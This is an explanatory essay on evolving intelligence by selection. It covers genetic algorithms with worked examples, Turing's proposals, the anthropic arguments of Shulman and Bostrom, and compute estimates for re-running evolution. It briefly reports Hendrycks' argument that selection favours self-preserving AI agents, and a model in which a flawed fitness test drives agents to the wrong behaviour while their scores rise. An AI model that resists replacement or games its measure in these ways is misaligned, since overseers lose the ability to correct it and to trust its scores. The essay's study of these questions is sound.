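# Evolving intelligent systems by selection: speed, designer goals and which goals survive

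## How selection works and how it is run on a computer

Selection is the process by which variants that do better leave more copies, so their heritable traits become more common. In nature it produced human intelligence without a designer. Computer scientists have imitated the process since the 1950s, mostly to solve engineering problems, in a field now called evolutionary computation. The idea of using selection to build an intelligent machine is slightly older.

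In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) estimated the work needed to write a program that could pass for a human in conversation. At Turing's own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, some sixty people would need fifty years, provided they threw nothing away. Turing wanted a faster method, and proposed programming the mind of a child instead of an adult and then educating it. The first child machine would not be right, so the experimenter would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution. The structure of the machine corresponds to the hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. Turing had already considered something similar, since Langdon, in *Genetic Programming entries for Alan M Turing*, quotes a 1948 report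 that lists a "genetical or evolutionary search", with survival value as its criterion.

Turing hoped the method would be faster than evolution, and gave two reasons. Survival of the fittest measures advantages slowly, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to measure them sooner. The experimenter also need not wait for random mutations, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it.

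### What selection requires

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard short statement of the conditions for evolution by natural selection in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals in a population must differ (variation), the variants must survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness), and offspring must resemble their parents (heredity). A variant's fitness is its expected success in being copied into the next generation. While all three conditions hold, the population will change.

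Lewontin's earlier wording of the heredity condition was too strict because it required fitness itself to pass from parent to offspring. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) gives a counterexample. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation, and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects reproduction. Lewontin's later versions require only that offspring resemble their parents in the trait.

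None of the conditions requires genes or cells. Lewontin pointed out that a population would evolve whether the resemblance between parent and offspring came from genes, from other material in the cell or from culture. Selection does not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with more food than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster than the other.

The RNA experiments of Sol Spiegelman and colleagues, which Lewontin describes, show selection in nearly its simplest form. The experimenters put RNA molecules in a test tube with a copying enzyme and the chemical building blocks of RNA. Copying errors produced mutants, and some mutants copied themselves faster than the original. When a substance that interferes with copying was present, the original type doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Starting from equal numbers, the mutant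 would outnumber the original by about 1,400 to one after 41 minutes at those rates. Without the substance, both types doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applies the conditions for selection to AI agents. He argues that agents differ in their algorithms, data and computing resources, that developers adapt new agents from earlier versions, and that more accurate, cheaper or more self-preserving agents are more likely to replace the rest. However, these conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks says that legal systems and catchy ideas meet them too, and meeting them doesn't determine how strong the selection is or which traits it favors.

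Evolution by selection requires the survivors to leave copies, so throwing away the worst of ten programs is not enough. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which one type dies more often than another and nobody reproduces, and largely accepts the usual answer that culling is part of natural selection but not sufficient for it. Variation in biology is mostly blind, meaning that changes arise without regard to whether they are likely to help, but Godfrey-Smith holds that selection can also act on variation that someone has steered towards improvement. Selection then explains less of the result, because the steering explains part of it. One example is Turing's experimenter, who thinks up useful mutations and keeps the ones that work.

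### Natural and artificial selection

Artificial selection is selection in which someone chooses which variants reproduce. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* recounts that Darwin modelled natural selection on the work of animal and plant breeders. Breeders had by then been selecting for thousands of years without knowing how traits are inherited. Godfrey-Smith thinks the distinction between artificial and natural selection has no theoretical importance within biology. A cow that a farmer prefers and a peacock that a peahen prefers both leave more offspring because they were chosen.

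The distinction matters more for computer programs because it determines where the criterion of success comes from. Eiben and Smith's *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things* distinguishes the two cases by when fitness is determined. In nature, an observer works out fitness afterwards by counting who reproduced. In an evolutionary algorithm, the designer decides in advance how to score fitness, and the scores drive reproduction. The scoring rule is called the fitness function. A designer who wants a light, stiff bridge might write a function that rewards stiffness and subtracts weight. The program would then keep whatever scored well, whether or not the designer would have liked it.

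Researchers can also leave the score out. In these open-ended experiments, programs called digital organisms copy themselves inside a computer, and whichever copy themselves most successfully become common. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) describes experiments with and without a score, and notes that the open-ended kind usually serves to study evolution and has no direct engineering purpose. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists other differences. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm follows a central schedule, with the whole population reproducing at once and staying the same size. Self-replicating programs are born and die at their own times, occupy particular places, and sometimes go extinct.

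*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, applies the distinction to advanced AI. It describes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criterion and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not.

### The genetic algorithm

The best-known form of artificial selection on a computer is the genetic algorithm, which John Holland invented in the 1960s and developed with students and colleagues at the University of Michigan. He originally wanted to study adaptation itself rather than solve particular problems.

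Candidate solutions must be written in a form that a program can alter, usually a string of ones and zeros. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, gives the example of a robot that has to cross a room full of obstacles in at most a hundred moves. Two bits can encode each move (forward, backward, left or right), so 200 bits can encode a complete route. The route's score depends on how close the robot ends up to the exit.

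The simple version then runs as follows:

1. Generate a population of random strings.
2. Score each string with the fitness function.
3. Select pairs of parents at random, giving strings with higher scores a better chance. The same string can be a parent more than once.
4. With some probability, recombine each pair: cut both strings at the same random point and swap the ends. Otherwise copy the parents unchanged. This operation has the name crossover.
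5. Mutate the offspring by flipping each bit with a small probability.
6. Replace the old population with the offspring and return to step 2.

A run typically lasts 50 to 500 generations, or longer. Mitchell's textbook *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* works through one round with four strings of eight bits, where a string's score is the number of ones it contains. The starting strings score 2, 6, 1 and 3, an average of 3. A string's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score, so at each draw the string with six ones has a 6 in 12 chance and the string with a single one has a 1 in 12 chance.

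Suppose the first two draws pick 11101110 and 00110100. Cutting both after the first bit and swapping the ends gives 10110100 and 01101110. The next two draws pick 11101110 again and 00100000, which are copied unchanged. Mutation then turns two ones into zeros, at the sixth bit of the first offspring and the first bit of the copied 11101110. The new average is 3.5 ones per string.

Mitchell stops there, but a second round can be worked out by hand. Suppose the draws pair 01101110 with 10110000, and then pair the two copies of 01101110 with each other. Crossover after the first bit turns the first pair into 00110000 and 11101110. The strings in the second pair are identical, so crossover doesn't change them, and this time no mutation occurs.

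| Starting population | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 00000110 (2) | 10110000 (3) | 00110000 (2) |
| 11101110 (6) | 01101110 (5) | 11101110 (6) |
| 00100000 (1) | 00100000 (1) | 01101110 (5) |
| 00110100 (3) | 01101110 (5) | 01101110 (5) |
| Average 3 | Average 3.5 | Average 4.5 |

The average has risen by half, but the best string is identical to one that was there at the start. That string disappeared in the first round, and crossover rebuilt it by chance in the second. Crossover can put more of a pair's ones into one string, but it never changes the total number of ones in the pair. The whole rise in the average therefore came from selection, and the two mutations made that rise smaller.

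Mutation is still necessary. All four starting strings end in zero, so selection and recombination alone cannot produce a string of eight ones. At the mutation rate Mitchell suggests, one in a thousand per bit, a mutation in the last position takes about 250 generations on average to appear in a population of four. Selection can also lose useful bits. After the second round, only the weakest string, 00110000, has a one in the fourth position, and there is a 62 per cent chance that none of the next four draws will select it. Practical populations are larger than four, partly for this reason.

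Steepest-ascent hill climbing, a more systematic search that Mitchell also describes, would do better on this problem. It takes one string, tries flipping each bit in turn, and keeps the best result. Starting from 11101110, it needs two rounds of eight trials to reach eight ones. But counting ones is unusually easy, because every correct change helps regardless of the others. On other problems, a hill climber can reach a point where every small change makes the candidate worse, even though a much better candidate exists elsewhere. It then stops and has to start again. Eiben and Smith find evolutionary methods competitive on problems with many such points, or with noisy scores, if enough computing power is available.

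### Gradient descent and reinforcement learning

Developers train today's AI systems mostly with gradient descent rather than genetic algorithms. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the network's error on some examples, then slightly adjusts all the parameters at once in the direction that reduces the error.

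Some researchers also see selection in the training of neural networks. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) argues that a network with more parameters than it needs starts with a wide variety of weight patterns, and that training amplifies the useful ones and diminishes the others. This resembles selection only in part, because nothing in the network reproduces, there is no population of rival networks, and the changes are not blind, since the direction of improvement is calculated before each change is made. Biologists have a looser notion that fits better. In *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, Thomas, Hamant, Lecointre and colleagues (2026) use "selection for function" for systems such as tumours and microbial communities, in which some configurations outlast others without clear reproduction at the level in question.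 They offer the term as a description of such systems, not as a rival cause to Darwinian selection.

Reinforcement learning is training in which behaviour that earns reward becomes more likely. Turing described an early version in a 1950 paper, in which a machine is built so that events shortly before a punishment signal are unlikely to recur, while those before a reward signal become more likely to recur. Turing built one such machine and taught it a few things, but admitted that his teaching methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

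Learning from rewards and punishments is closer to selection than ordinary gradient descent is. The learner tries varied behaviour, often with a random element, and what scores well becomes more frequent. But a single learner changes over its own lifetime, whereas a genetic algorithm replaces one set of individuals with another. Reward learning also overlaps with gradient descent in neural networks, where developers commonly use gradient descent to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Turing saw a limitation that applies to any method that learns from scores alone. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. Turing therefore wanted to give the machine instructions in a language as well.

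### Speed and direction

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, put Turing's hope of beating evolution into a mathematical model. Individuals in the model choose between two actions, and only those whose action suits the current state of the environment leave offspring. After the environment changes, they count how many generations a population needs to recover most of its lost growth. Under plain natural selection, this can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour is rare at the outset, much as the toy example has to wait for its last bit. Populations whose members learn and pass on what they learned do not depend on the best behaviour being common at the outset. Populations whose members also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best recover even faster, provided learning is effective enough.

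But if the model's test for picking the best variant measures the wrong thing, generating more variants only brings the population to the wrong behaviour sooner, while its measured performance keeps improving. Selection on actual outcomes can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly. A model with two actions cannot show how large these effects would be in real AI systems, but it does show that a faster search does not correct a bad test and can make its effects worse.

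Three questions follow. Can selection on computers produce capable agents faster than nature did, and at an affordable cost? Would those agents share the goals of the designer who wrote the fitness function, or have other goals that happened to score well? Which goals can last once agents compete and no one is choosing among them?

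## Whether human evolution shows that machine intelligence can be evolved, and at what computing cost

Several writers have taken the evolution of human intelligence as evidence that people can produce comparable intelligence in machines. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec drew a comparison with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people achieved it, and Moravec thought evolved brains show the same for intelligence. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued more formally that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without miracles, and that if evolution can do this, people can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.

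Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examined the argument in detail in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*. They defined human-level intelligence as the ability to match or exceed people in virtually every domain of interest. They pointed out that the argument leaves open whether engineers would copy evolution's method or use another, and that the two possibilities need different support.

### Two versions of the argument

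The "argument from problem difficulty" treats evolution as a clue to how hard the problem is, whatever method the engineers use:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then it was "non-hard" for evolutionary processes to do so.
3. If it was non-hard for evolution, then engineers should not find it extremely difficult to build a machine with human-level intelligence.
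4. If they would not find it extremely difficult, they will probably manage it fairly soon.
5. Therefore engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

The "argument from evolutionary algorithms" keeps premises 1 and 2 but has engineers repeat what evolution did. It continues:

3. Before long, people will have computers fast enough to run genetic algorithms with as much cumulative selection as human ancestry involved, and to finish on a human timescale.
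4. Therefore people will before long be able to match some of evolution's results with genetic algorithms, including human-level intelligence.

The step from evolution to engineers in the first version looks natural because engineers have advantages that evolution lacks. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman lists theory, planning, foresight and non-random search. Evolution has larger populations and more time, but fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission were all hard for evolution and fairly easy for modern civilisation. Shulman therefore treats the fact that something evolved as an upper bound on how hard it is to produce, and expects engineers to need much less effort than that.

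The claim is more guarded in the joint paper, which says that optimism about engineers needs evidence from outside the evolutionary argument. Too much optimism would also make the argument pointless, because sufficiently ingenious engineers could solve even problems that were extremely difficult for evolution. Most of the paper is about premise 2, which both versions of the argument share.

### The observation selection effect

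Shulman and Bostrom describe two ways the world could be. Under Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so evolution produces human-level intelligence only by extraordinary luck, on one in 10^1000 planets with life.

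Anyone who asks how hard intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it evolved. This would be true however unlikely the event was, because planets where it didn't happen have nobody on them to ask. We therefore can't infer from the evolution of intelligence on Earth that it isn't very hard to evolve. This bias, in which only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them, is called an observation selection effect. Shulman illustrates it by comparing intelligence with sonar. If sonar were very hard to evolve, people would probably live on a planet without it, so finding it in bats and dolphins is evidence that it is not very hard.

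We can't work out how many trials evolution needed to produce human intelligence by counting the creatures that have lived on Earth. Eric Baum very roughly estimated their number at between 10^30 and 10^40, and argued that evolution could not have searched the possible genomes by brute force with so few trials. But as Shulman and Bostrom note, Baum considered only one planet. If evolution has run on an enormous number of planets, and humans live on a lucky one, human intelligence took far more trials than that.

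Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. One approach uses the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), under which observers should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers in their reference class, which might be "humans" or "intelligent beings". Another adds the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), under which observers should, other things equal, favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

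An imaginary coin toss shows how the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA) differ. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. One of these people learns that her room number is between 1 and 10. Under SSA, she starts with even odds. Everyone in the heads case has a number in that range, but only 1 per cent of people in the tails case do, so she should now believe in heads with probability 100/101. Under SIA, she should start out thinking tails a hundred times as likely as heads, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Learning that her number is between 1 and 10 cancels this, and she ends with even odds.

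SSA and SIA give very different results when applied to evolution. Under SSA, if the reference class is intelligent beings that evolved, the fact that humans evolved does not change the odds, because all such beings find that evolution produced their ancestors, whether intelligence is hard to evolve or not. Under SIA, someone who began with even odds should conclude that Non-hard Intelligence is 10^1000 times as likely as Hard Intelligence, because it would put people in the same position on 10^1000 times as many planets. Evidence favouring Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one would only reduce that factor to 10^976.

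Combined with what humans observe, SIA favours an intermediate difficulty over the easiest evolution imaginable. Intelligence would take billions of years to evolve but appear fairly reliably. If it usually arose quickly, few observers would find themselves, as humans do, on a planet 4.5 billion years old with no sign of other civilisations. Shulman and Bostrom add that the simulation hypothesis complicates this inference, because SIA also tends to favour the view that humans live in a computer simulation, where observers could be very numerous. They still find that all known applications of SIA make the probability of Hard Intelligence negligible.

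One objection to SIA is that it settles the question with almost no evidence from biology. Another is that it implies that anyone who gives some probability to the existence of infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain of it. People who accept these consequences can accept premise 2 without further evidence, but everyone else needs evidence that remains informative despite the selection effect.

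### Evidence from other animals

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar traits, is informative even under SSA, because human observers were bound to find intelligence in their own line of descent whether or not it had evolved in others.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Nematodes and earthworms also descend from it. Octopuses nevertheless developed large central nervous systems, memory, visual communication and tool use. Humans last shared an ancestor with crows and ravens about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from the human one about 100 million years ago, use tools and can pass the mirror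 test, in which an animal must recognise its own reflection.

These cases make it unlikely that learning, memory and tool use needed extraordinary luck once early nervous systems existed. Each barrier that the animals rule out lowers the total probability that intelligence was hard to evolve, since that total is the sum over all the ways it could have been hard. Shulman finds three possibilities still open:

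- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from a flatworm-like start.
- A hard step lies between the abilities of crows, octopuses or chimpanzees and those of humans.
- The brain of the common ancestor happened to have a design that later evolution could easily extend, and this was the lucky part.

The third possibility is hard to dismiss because all of these animals inherited their nervous systems from a common ancestor. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the lineages' common ancestor already had. Intelligence could similarly have depended on some obscure feature of early neurons, and that feature could have been extremely improbable.

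No evidence from animals counts against the second possibility, because no other living species has reached human-level ability. An octopus's cleverness may also not scale up, just as a chess program can beat any person at chess but be useless for other tasks. However, the lack of a second intelligent species is weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence is hard to evolve. Humans have caused mass extinctions, and all the other hominids have died out. If the first species to develop technology usually prevents a second from appearing, most civilisations will be alone even where intelligence evolves easily.

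### Evidence from the timing of evolution

The timing of human evolution is separate evidence. Earth is about 4.54 billion years old, and the expanding Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in somewhat more than a billion years. Humans therefore appeared about four fifths of the way through the time available for them to evolve.

The physicist Brandon Carter concluded from this that evolution typically needs far more time to produce intelligence than a planet has, and that most planets like Earth never produce it. The time needed has no obvious connection with the lifetime of a star, so it would be a coincidence if the two were similar. Evolution therefore probably needs either far less time than a planet has or far more. If it needed far less, humans should have appeared earlier than they did.

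The same facts also limit how many improbable steps evolution can have needed. Shulman and Bostrom quote an example from the economist Robin Hanson that explains why. Someone has one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we look only at the people who succeed. In their attempts, the two easy locks take about their usual time, but the three hard ones each take roughly the same time, and about that much time tends to be left at the end. A lock that normally takes a million years would take about as long in these successful attempts as one that normally takes ten hours.

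In evolution, a hard step is one that would take longer, on average, than the whole period in which a planet is habitable. In the simplest model, the chance of completing n hard steps within a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power n. Among planets that complete all n steps, the share that do so within the first four fifths of the habitable period is therefore 0.8 to the power n. With three hard steps that share is 51 per cent, with seven it is 21 per cent, the figure Hanson reached, with twenty about 1 per cent, and with a hundred about two in ten billion. Shulman settles on between zero and seven hard steps.

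If the hard steps are spread fairly evenly over billions of years, it is very unlikely that more than one fell within the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees separated. Early steps, such as the origin of life or of multicellular life, may have been astronomically hard, but that difficulty may not matter to an engineer who already has a computer.

However, the model limits only the number of hard steps, not their difficulty. A single step could have odds of one in 10^1000 and leave no trace in the timing. The model can also miss dead ends. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, the first design to appear fills the available niches, and few designs can evolve into human-level brains. Intelligence would then be rare, even though the history of the planets that produced it would look ordinary.

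Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA strongly supports premise 2 and that SSA gives it perhaps moderate support. The evidence is best for the stretch between the first nervous systems and brains like a crow's, where both the animals and the timing suggest that evolving intelligence was not very difficult. The evidence is much weaker for the origin of neurons and for the last stretch to human ability.

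### The price of a re-run

If premise 2 is true and evolution did not need exceptional luck, the second version of the argument depends on whether anyone could get enough computing power to repeat the process. Mathematical models put upper limits on how much selection can gain per generation, but Shulman and Bostrom take the simpler approach of estimating how much computing it would take to simulate the brains that evolution used.

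A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. FLOP per second measures a computer's speed, and total FLOP measures the size of a computation. The calculation has three inputs.

The first is the number of neurons alive at one time. Most living things are microbes, which an engineer can ignore because a computer runs on electricity and doesn't require reinventing the chemistry of the cell. About 10^19 insects are alive today. If each had the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, they would have 10^24 in total. This estimate is deliberately high, because many small insects have only a few thousand neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiply it by ten to include small crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals, which gives 10^25. Humans before agriculture add little, since there were fewer than ten million of them, with fewer than 10^18 neurons in total.

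The second input is time. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, and Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the simulation must simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. It therefore has to run 10^9 times faster than evolution did.

The third is the amount of computation needed to simulate one neuron for one second, which depends on the level of detail. Very simple models need about 1,000 FLOP. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces the electrical behaviour of a real neuron, needs 1.2 million. Models that divide each neuron into many compartments need 1,000 to 10,000 times more than the Hodgkin–Huxley model. Models that treat groups of neurons as units need 100 to 1,000 times less than the very simple models.

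Multiplying the three inputs gives the speed required, and multiplying again by the roughly 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives the total:

| Level of detail | FLOP per second for each neuron | Speed needed to finish in a year (FLOP per second) | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
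| Hodgkin–Huxley | about 10^6 | 10^40 | 3 × 10^47 |
| Many compartments | about 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 3 × 10^50 to 3 × 10^51 |

The published range is 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second. The upper figure follows from the inputs, but the lower one doesn't, because the paper's least computationally demanding neuron model gives 10^34, a thousand times more. Applying the reduction for grouped neurons twice would produce the published lower figure, though the paper doesn't show the calculation.

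The correction helps Shulman and Bostrom's case. The fastest supercomputer at the time, the Japanese K computer, performed 10^16 FLOP per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. They wrote that even a century of such progress would not close the gap. Reaching the printed 10^31 from 10^16 would take almost exactly a century, which would have made the claim borderline, but reaching 10^34 would take about 120 years.

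### Cotra's estimate and today's training runs

The best-known later estimate is in Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra asked when developers could afford the computing for "transformative AI", meaning software with an effect on the world at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. She used six biological quantities to estimate how much computing that would take. One, the evolution anchor, was all the computation animal brains have performed since the first neurons.

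Sempere's *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* quotes Cotra's calculation. Neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds. About 10^21 nematodes, a group of small worms, are alive at any one time, and each performs about 10,000 FLOP per second, which makes 10^25 FLOP per second for all of them. Multiplying this rate by 10^16 seconds gives a total of 10^41 FLOP. Cotra also estimated that the brains of today's seven billion people together perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, but she based the total on the worms because the human population was far smaller for nearly all of history.

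Her total is within a factor of about three of the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because they counted mainly insects while she counted worms, and the totals are close only if the way of simulating neurons that takes the least computation is good enough. With the very simple single-neuron models, their figure would be 3,000 times higher than hers.

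Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used in AI, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run in its 2026 data, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Cotra's estimate is 2 × 10^14 times larger, and Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range is about 10^15 to 10^25 times larger.

Developers keep many of these figures private, so larger runs may exist. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its leading models have mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including training after the initial phase. A reply points out that the company's largest models may still have used more. But an unreported run ten times the size of Grok 4's would narrow the gap by only one of its fourteen orders of magnitude.

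The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $35 billion. At roughly 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip, it would need more than four trillion years to perform 10^41 FLOP. Epoch AI also finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, a training run would reach Cotra's figure in about twenty years and the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range in about thirty-five. But part of the growth comes from spending more money on chips, and spending can't keep rising while computing grows by fourteen orders of magnitude.

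### Corrections that raise the price

Both estimates include the computing needed to simulate brains but not the environment they lived in. Sempere objects that neurons respond to stimuli, so a program that simulates them must also compute what the animals would see, touch and eat. Similarly, a program that learns Go has to keep track of the board as well as run the player. It is unclear how detailed the simulated environment would have to be. Sempere's examples range from the video game Minecraft, which runs on about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, to a whole planet with a complex atmosphere.

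*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, estimates how much computation a simulated environment would need. Running the hardware for one game of Minecraft for a billion years would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and running the hardware for a simulation of Earth's atmosphere would take about 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible beside 10^41 FLOP. However, the game was built for a few players rather than 10^21 worms, and the atmosphere simulation includes no food for them.

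If the environment received as much computing as the brains in Cotra's estimate, every square metre of Earth's surface would get about 2 × 10^10 FLOP per second, which is a lot for simple physics, but each worm would get only 10,000 FLOP per second. Simulating the environment could therefore take a modest amount of extra computing if the necessary detail depends on area, but a very large amount if every animal needs its own detailed world.

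A blogger whom Ahuja and Schmidt discuss arrived at a far higher figure, 10^60 FLOP, by proposing to simulate living things and their surroundings atom by atom. They think the calculation's allowance of one FLOP per atom per second is much too low, and they call its multiplier for other species and the environment arbitrary. Shulman and Bostrom accept that complete physical accuracy would make the project hopeless, but they doubt that copying nature closely is the best way to evolve intelligence. They expect more from an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning and does not demand fast instincts or excellent eyesight.

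The forecaster Ege Erdil based his estimate on energy. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, so Earth's energy supply limits how many erasures can have taken place on it. After adjusting for how far real processes fall short of Landauer's limit, Erdil arrived at about 10^45 FLOP for the last billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the energy efficiency of a human brain or a whole human body, which lowered the total to between 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP. Their result is close to Cotra's figure, though it uses different inputs. However, it estimates the information processing that evolution itself may have done. Simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself used, so the result is not an upper limit on the computation needed to re-run evolution.

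Evolving intelligence could also take more computing if it depends on luck. If intelligence appears on only a few of the planets where it could, simulating one planet would probably fail to produce it, and the programmers would have to simulate many. Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's estimate that this adds at most six orders of magnitude to the computing needed, based on a model of Hanson's in which intelligent life is rare. Erdil also gives a reason for adding nothing. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence all appeared within the last 10 million years, they probably did not include a hard step, because the model would put the latest hard step around 300 million years ago. Under Hard Intelligence, as Shulman and Bostrom define it, no realistic increase in computing would be enough.

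### Evolution's waste

Evolution was not trying to produce intelligence, and a programmer who was trying could avoid much of what it did. Shulman and Bostrom list several kinds of waste:

- Selection acted on many traits that have nothing to do with intelligence. Immune systems and parasites, for instance, have spent a very long time evolving against each other.
- Intelligence has costs, such as higher energy use and slower maturation, and these can outweigh the benefits of smarter behaviour. Natural selection then works against it.
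- In very dangerous environments animals die before better learning can pay off.
- Populations get stuck on designs that no small change improves. A programmer could notice this and change how widely the search explores, or provide a smooth series of harder and harder intelligence tests.
- Mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring.
- Evolution makes no use of similarities between the effects of different mutations.

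Evolution tested each animal by letting it live, but a program might measure a candidate's competence in far fewer operations than it takes to simulate a lifetime of brain activity. A search may also need much smaller populations than those in nature, which were as large as their food supply allowed.

Shulman and Bostrom find no good basis for saying whether the total saving would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A saving of 5 orders of magnitude from Cotra's 10^41 FLOP would leave the project far out of reach, and a saving of 10 would still leave it 20,000 times larger than Grok 4's training run. A saving of 25 from the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range would leave about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training runs today. The same saving from the bottom of their range would leave 3 × 10^16 FLOP, which a single modern chip could perform in about half a minute.

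With that much uncertainty, the estimates can rule out a literal re-run of evolution in the near future but can't show how much computing a well-designed search would need. Shulman and Bostrom similarly doubt that savings in computing could make the argument from evolutionary algorithms work, and rely instead on the argument from problem difficulty.

### How the 2020 forecast has fared

Cotra's evolution figure was one part of a larger forecast, which gave 2052 as the median date at which transformative AI would become affordable. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviewed the forecast in 2026. The date now seems about twenty years too late, but much of the reasoning has held up. AI improved mainly through more computing, as Cotra expected, and her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close.

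Cotra's largest error was in her forecast of progress in algorithms. She expected better methods to make each unit of computing about 30 per cent more useful every year, but the actual rate was about 200 per cent. She had relied mainly on a study of how much computing it took each year to match an image-recognition system from 2012. Matching it was an easy task by 2020 standards, and progress on harder tasks was faster. Cotra had said she'd spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

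"Effective compute" combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of its use. According to the review, it grew about 10.7-fold a year, compared with an expected 3.6-fold. After five years at those rates, developers would have about 230 times as much as the forecast implied. A later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, gave a median date of 2043, but with the updated growth rates it gives 2030.

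None of this tests the evolution estimate. Cotra gave the evolution anchor only 10 per cent of the weight in her forecast, and Astral Codex Ten finds that removing every anchor except the most plausible one, based on a single human brain, barely changes the result. The review puts the evolution anchor at 10^45 FLOP, but the calculation in Cotra's report comes to 10^41. The unexpected progress in algorithms was also in training neural networks, and it doesn't reduce the computation needed to simulate a worm. Even a 230-fold error is small compared with a gap of fourteen orders of magnitude.

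Ahuja and Schmidt report that Marius Hobbhahn thought the anchor deserved a weight of only 3 per cent because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient. Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected biological anchors altogether, because he expected advanced AI to depend on new kinds of algorithm whose computing needs nobody could work out from biology. According to Astral Codex Ten, no change of that size had occurred by 2026. But Yudkowsky also argued that AI would arrive sooner than the forecast implied, either because existing methods would succeed early or because researchers would find new ones, and that part of his argument has held up well.

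### AI built by other means

Developers have since built AI systems that handle many tasks which take skilled people hours or longer. They trained these systems mostly with gradient descent, which does not have to wait for helpful mutations. This supports Moravec and Chalmers's conclusion, but it also makes their argument from evolution less necessary, since the systems themselves are evidence that engineers can build capable machines.

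It also gives some support to premise 2. If workable designs for intelligence were as rare as Hard Intelligence implies, a method that improves a network in small steps should not have got this far. But the networks learned largely from text and images made by people, whose intelligence had already evolved. Natural selection had no such material to start from, so the networks' success is weaker evidence about what blind variation can produce from a primitive nervous system.

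Today's AI provides almost no evidence about how much computation it would take to evolve intelligence. Shulman's bound works in only one direction. Engineers should not be far from matching what evolution has produced, but they may achieve things far beyond evolution's reach, such as nuclear fission. Aircraft proved that machines could fly, but they were not evidence that it would be easy to breed a flying animal from a lizard. Similarly, the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used for Grok 4 is the computation for training a network on human data, which doesn't tell us how much it would take to repeat a billion years of selection.

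A programmer using selection does not have to repeat the years that evolution took. The search can start from programs that people have written or networks trained by gradient descent, and test them on short tasks. The computation it needs depends on how many candidates it tries and how much each test takes, not on how many worms have ever lived.

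## How much selection can gain per generation, compared with learning by gradients

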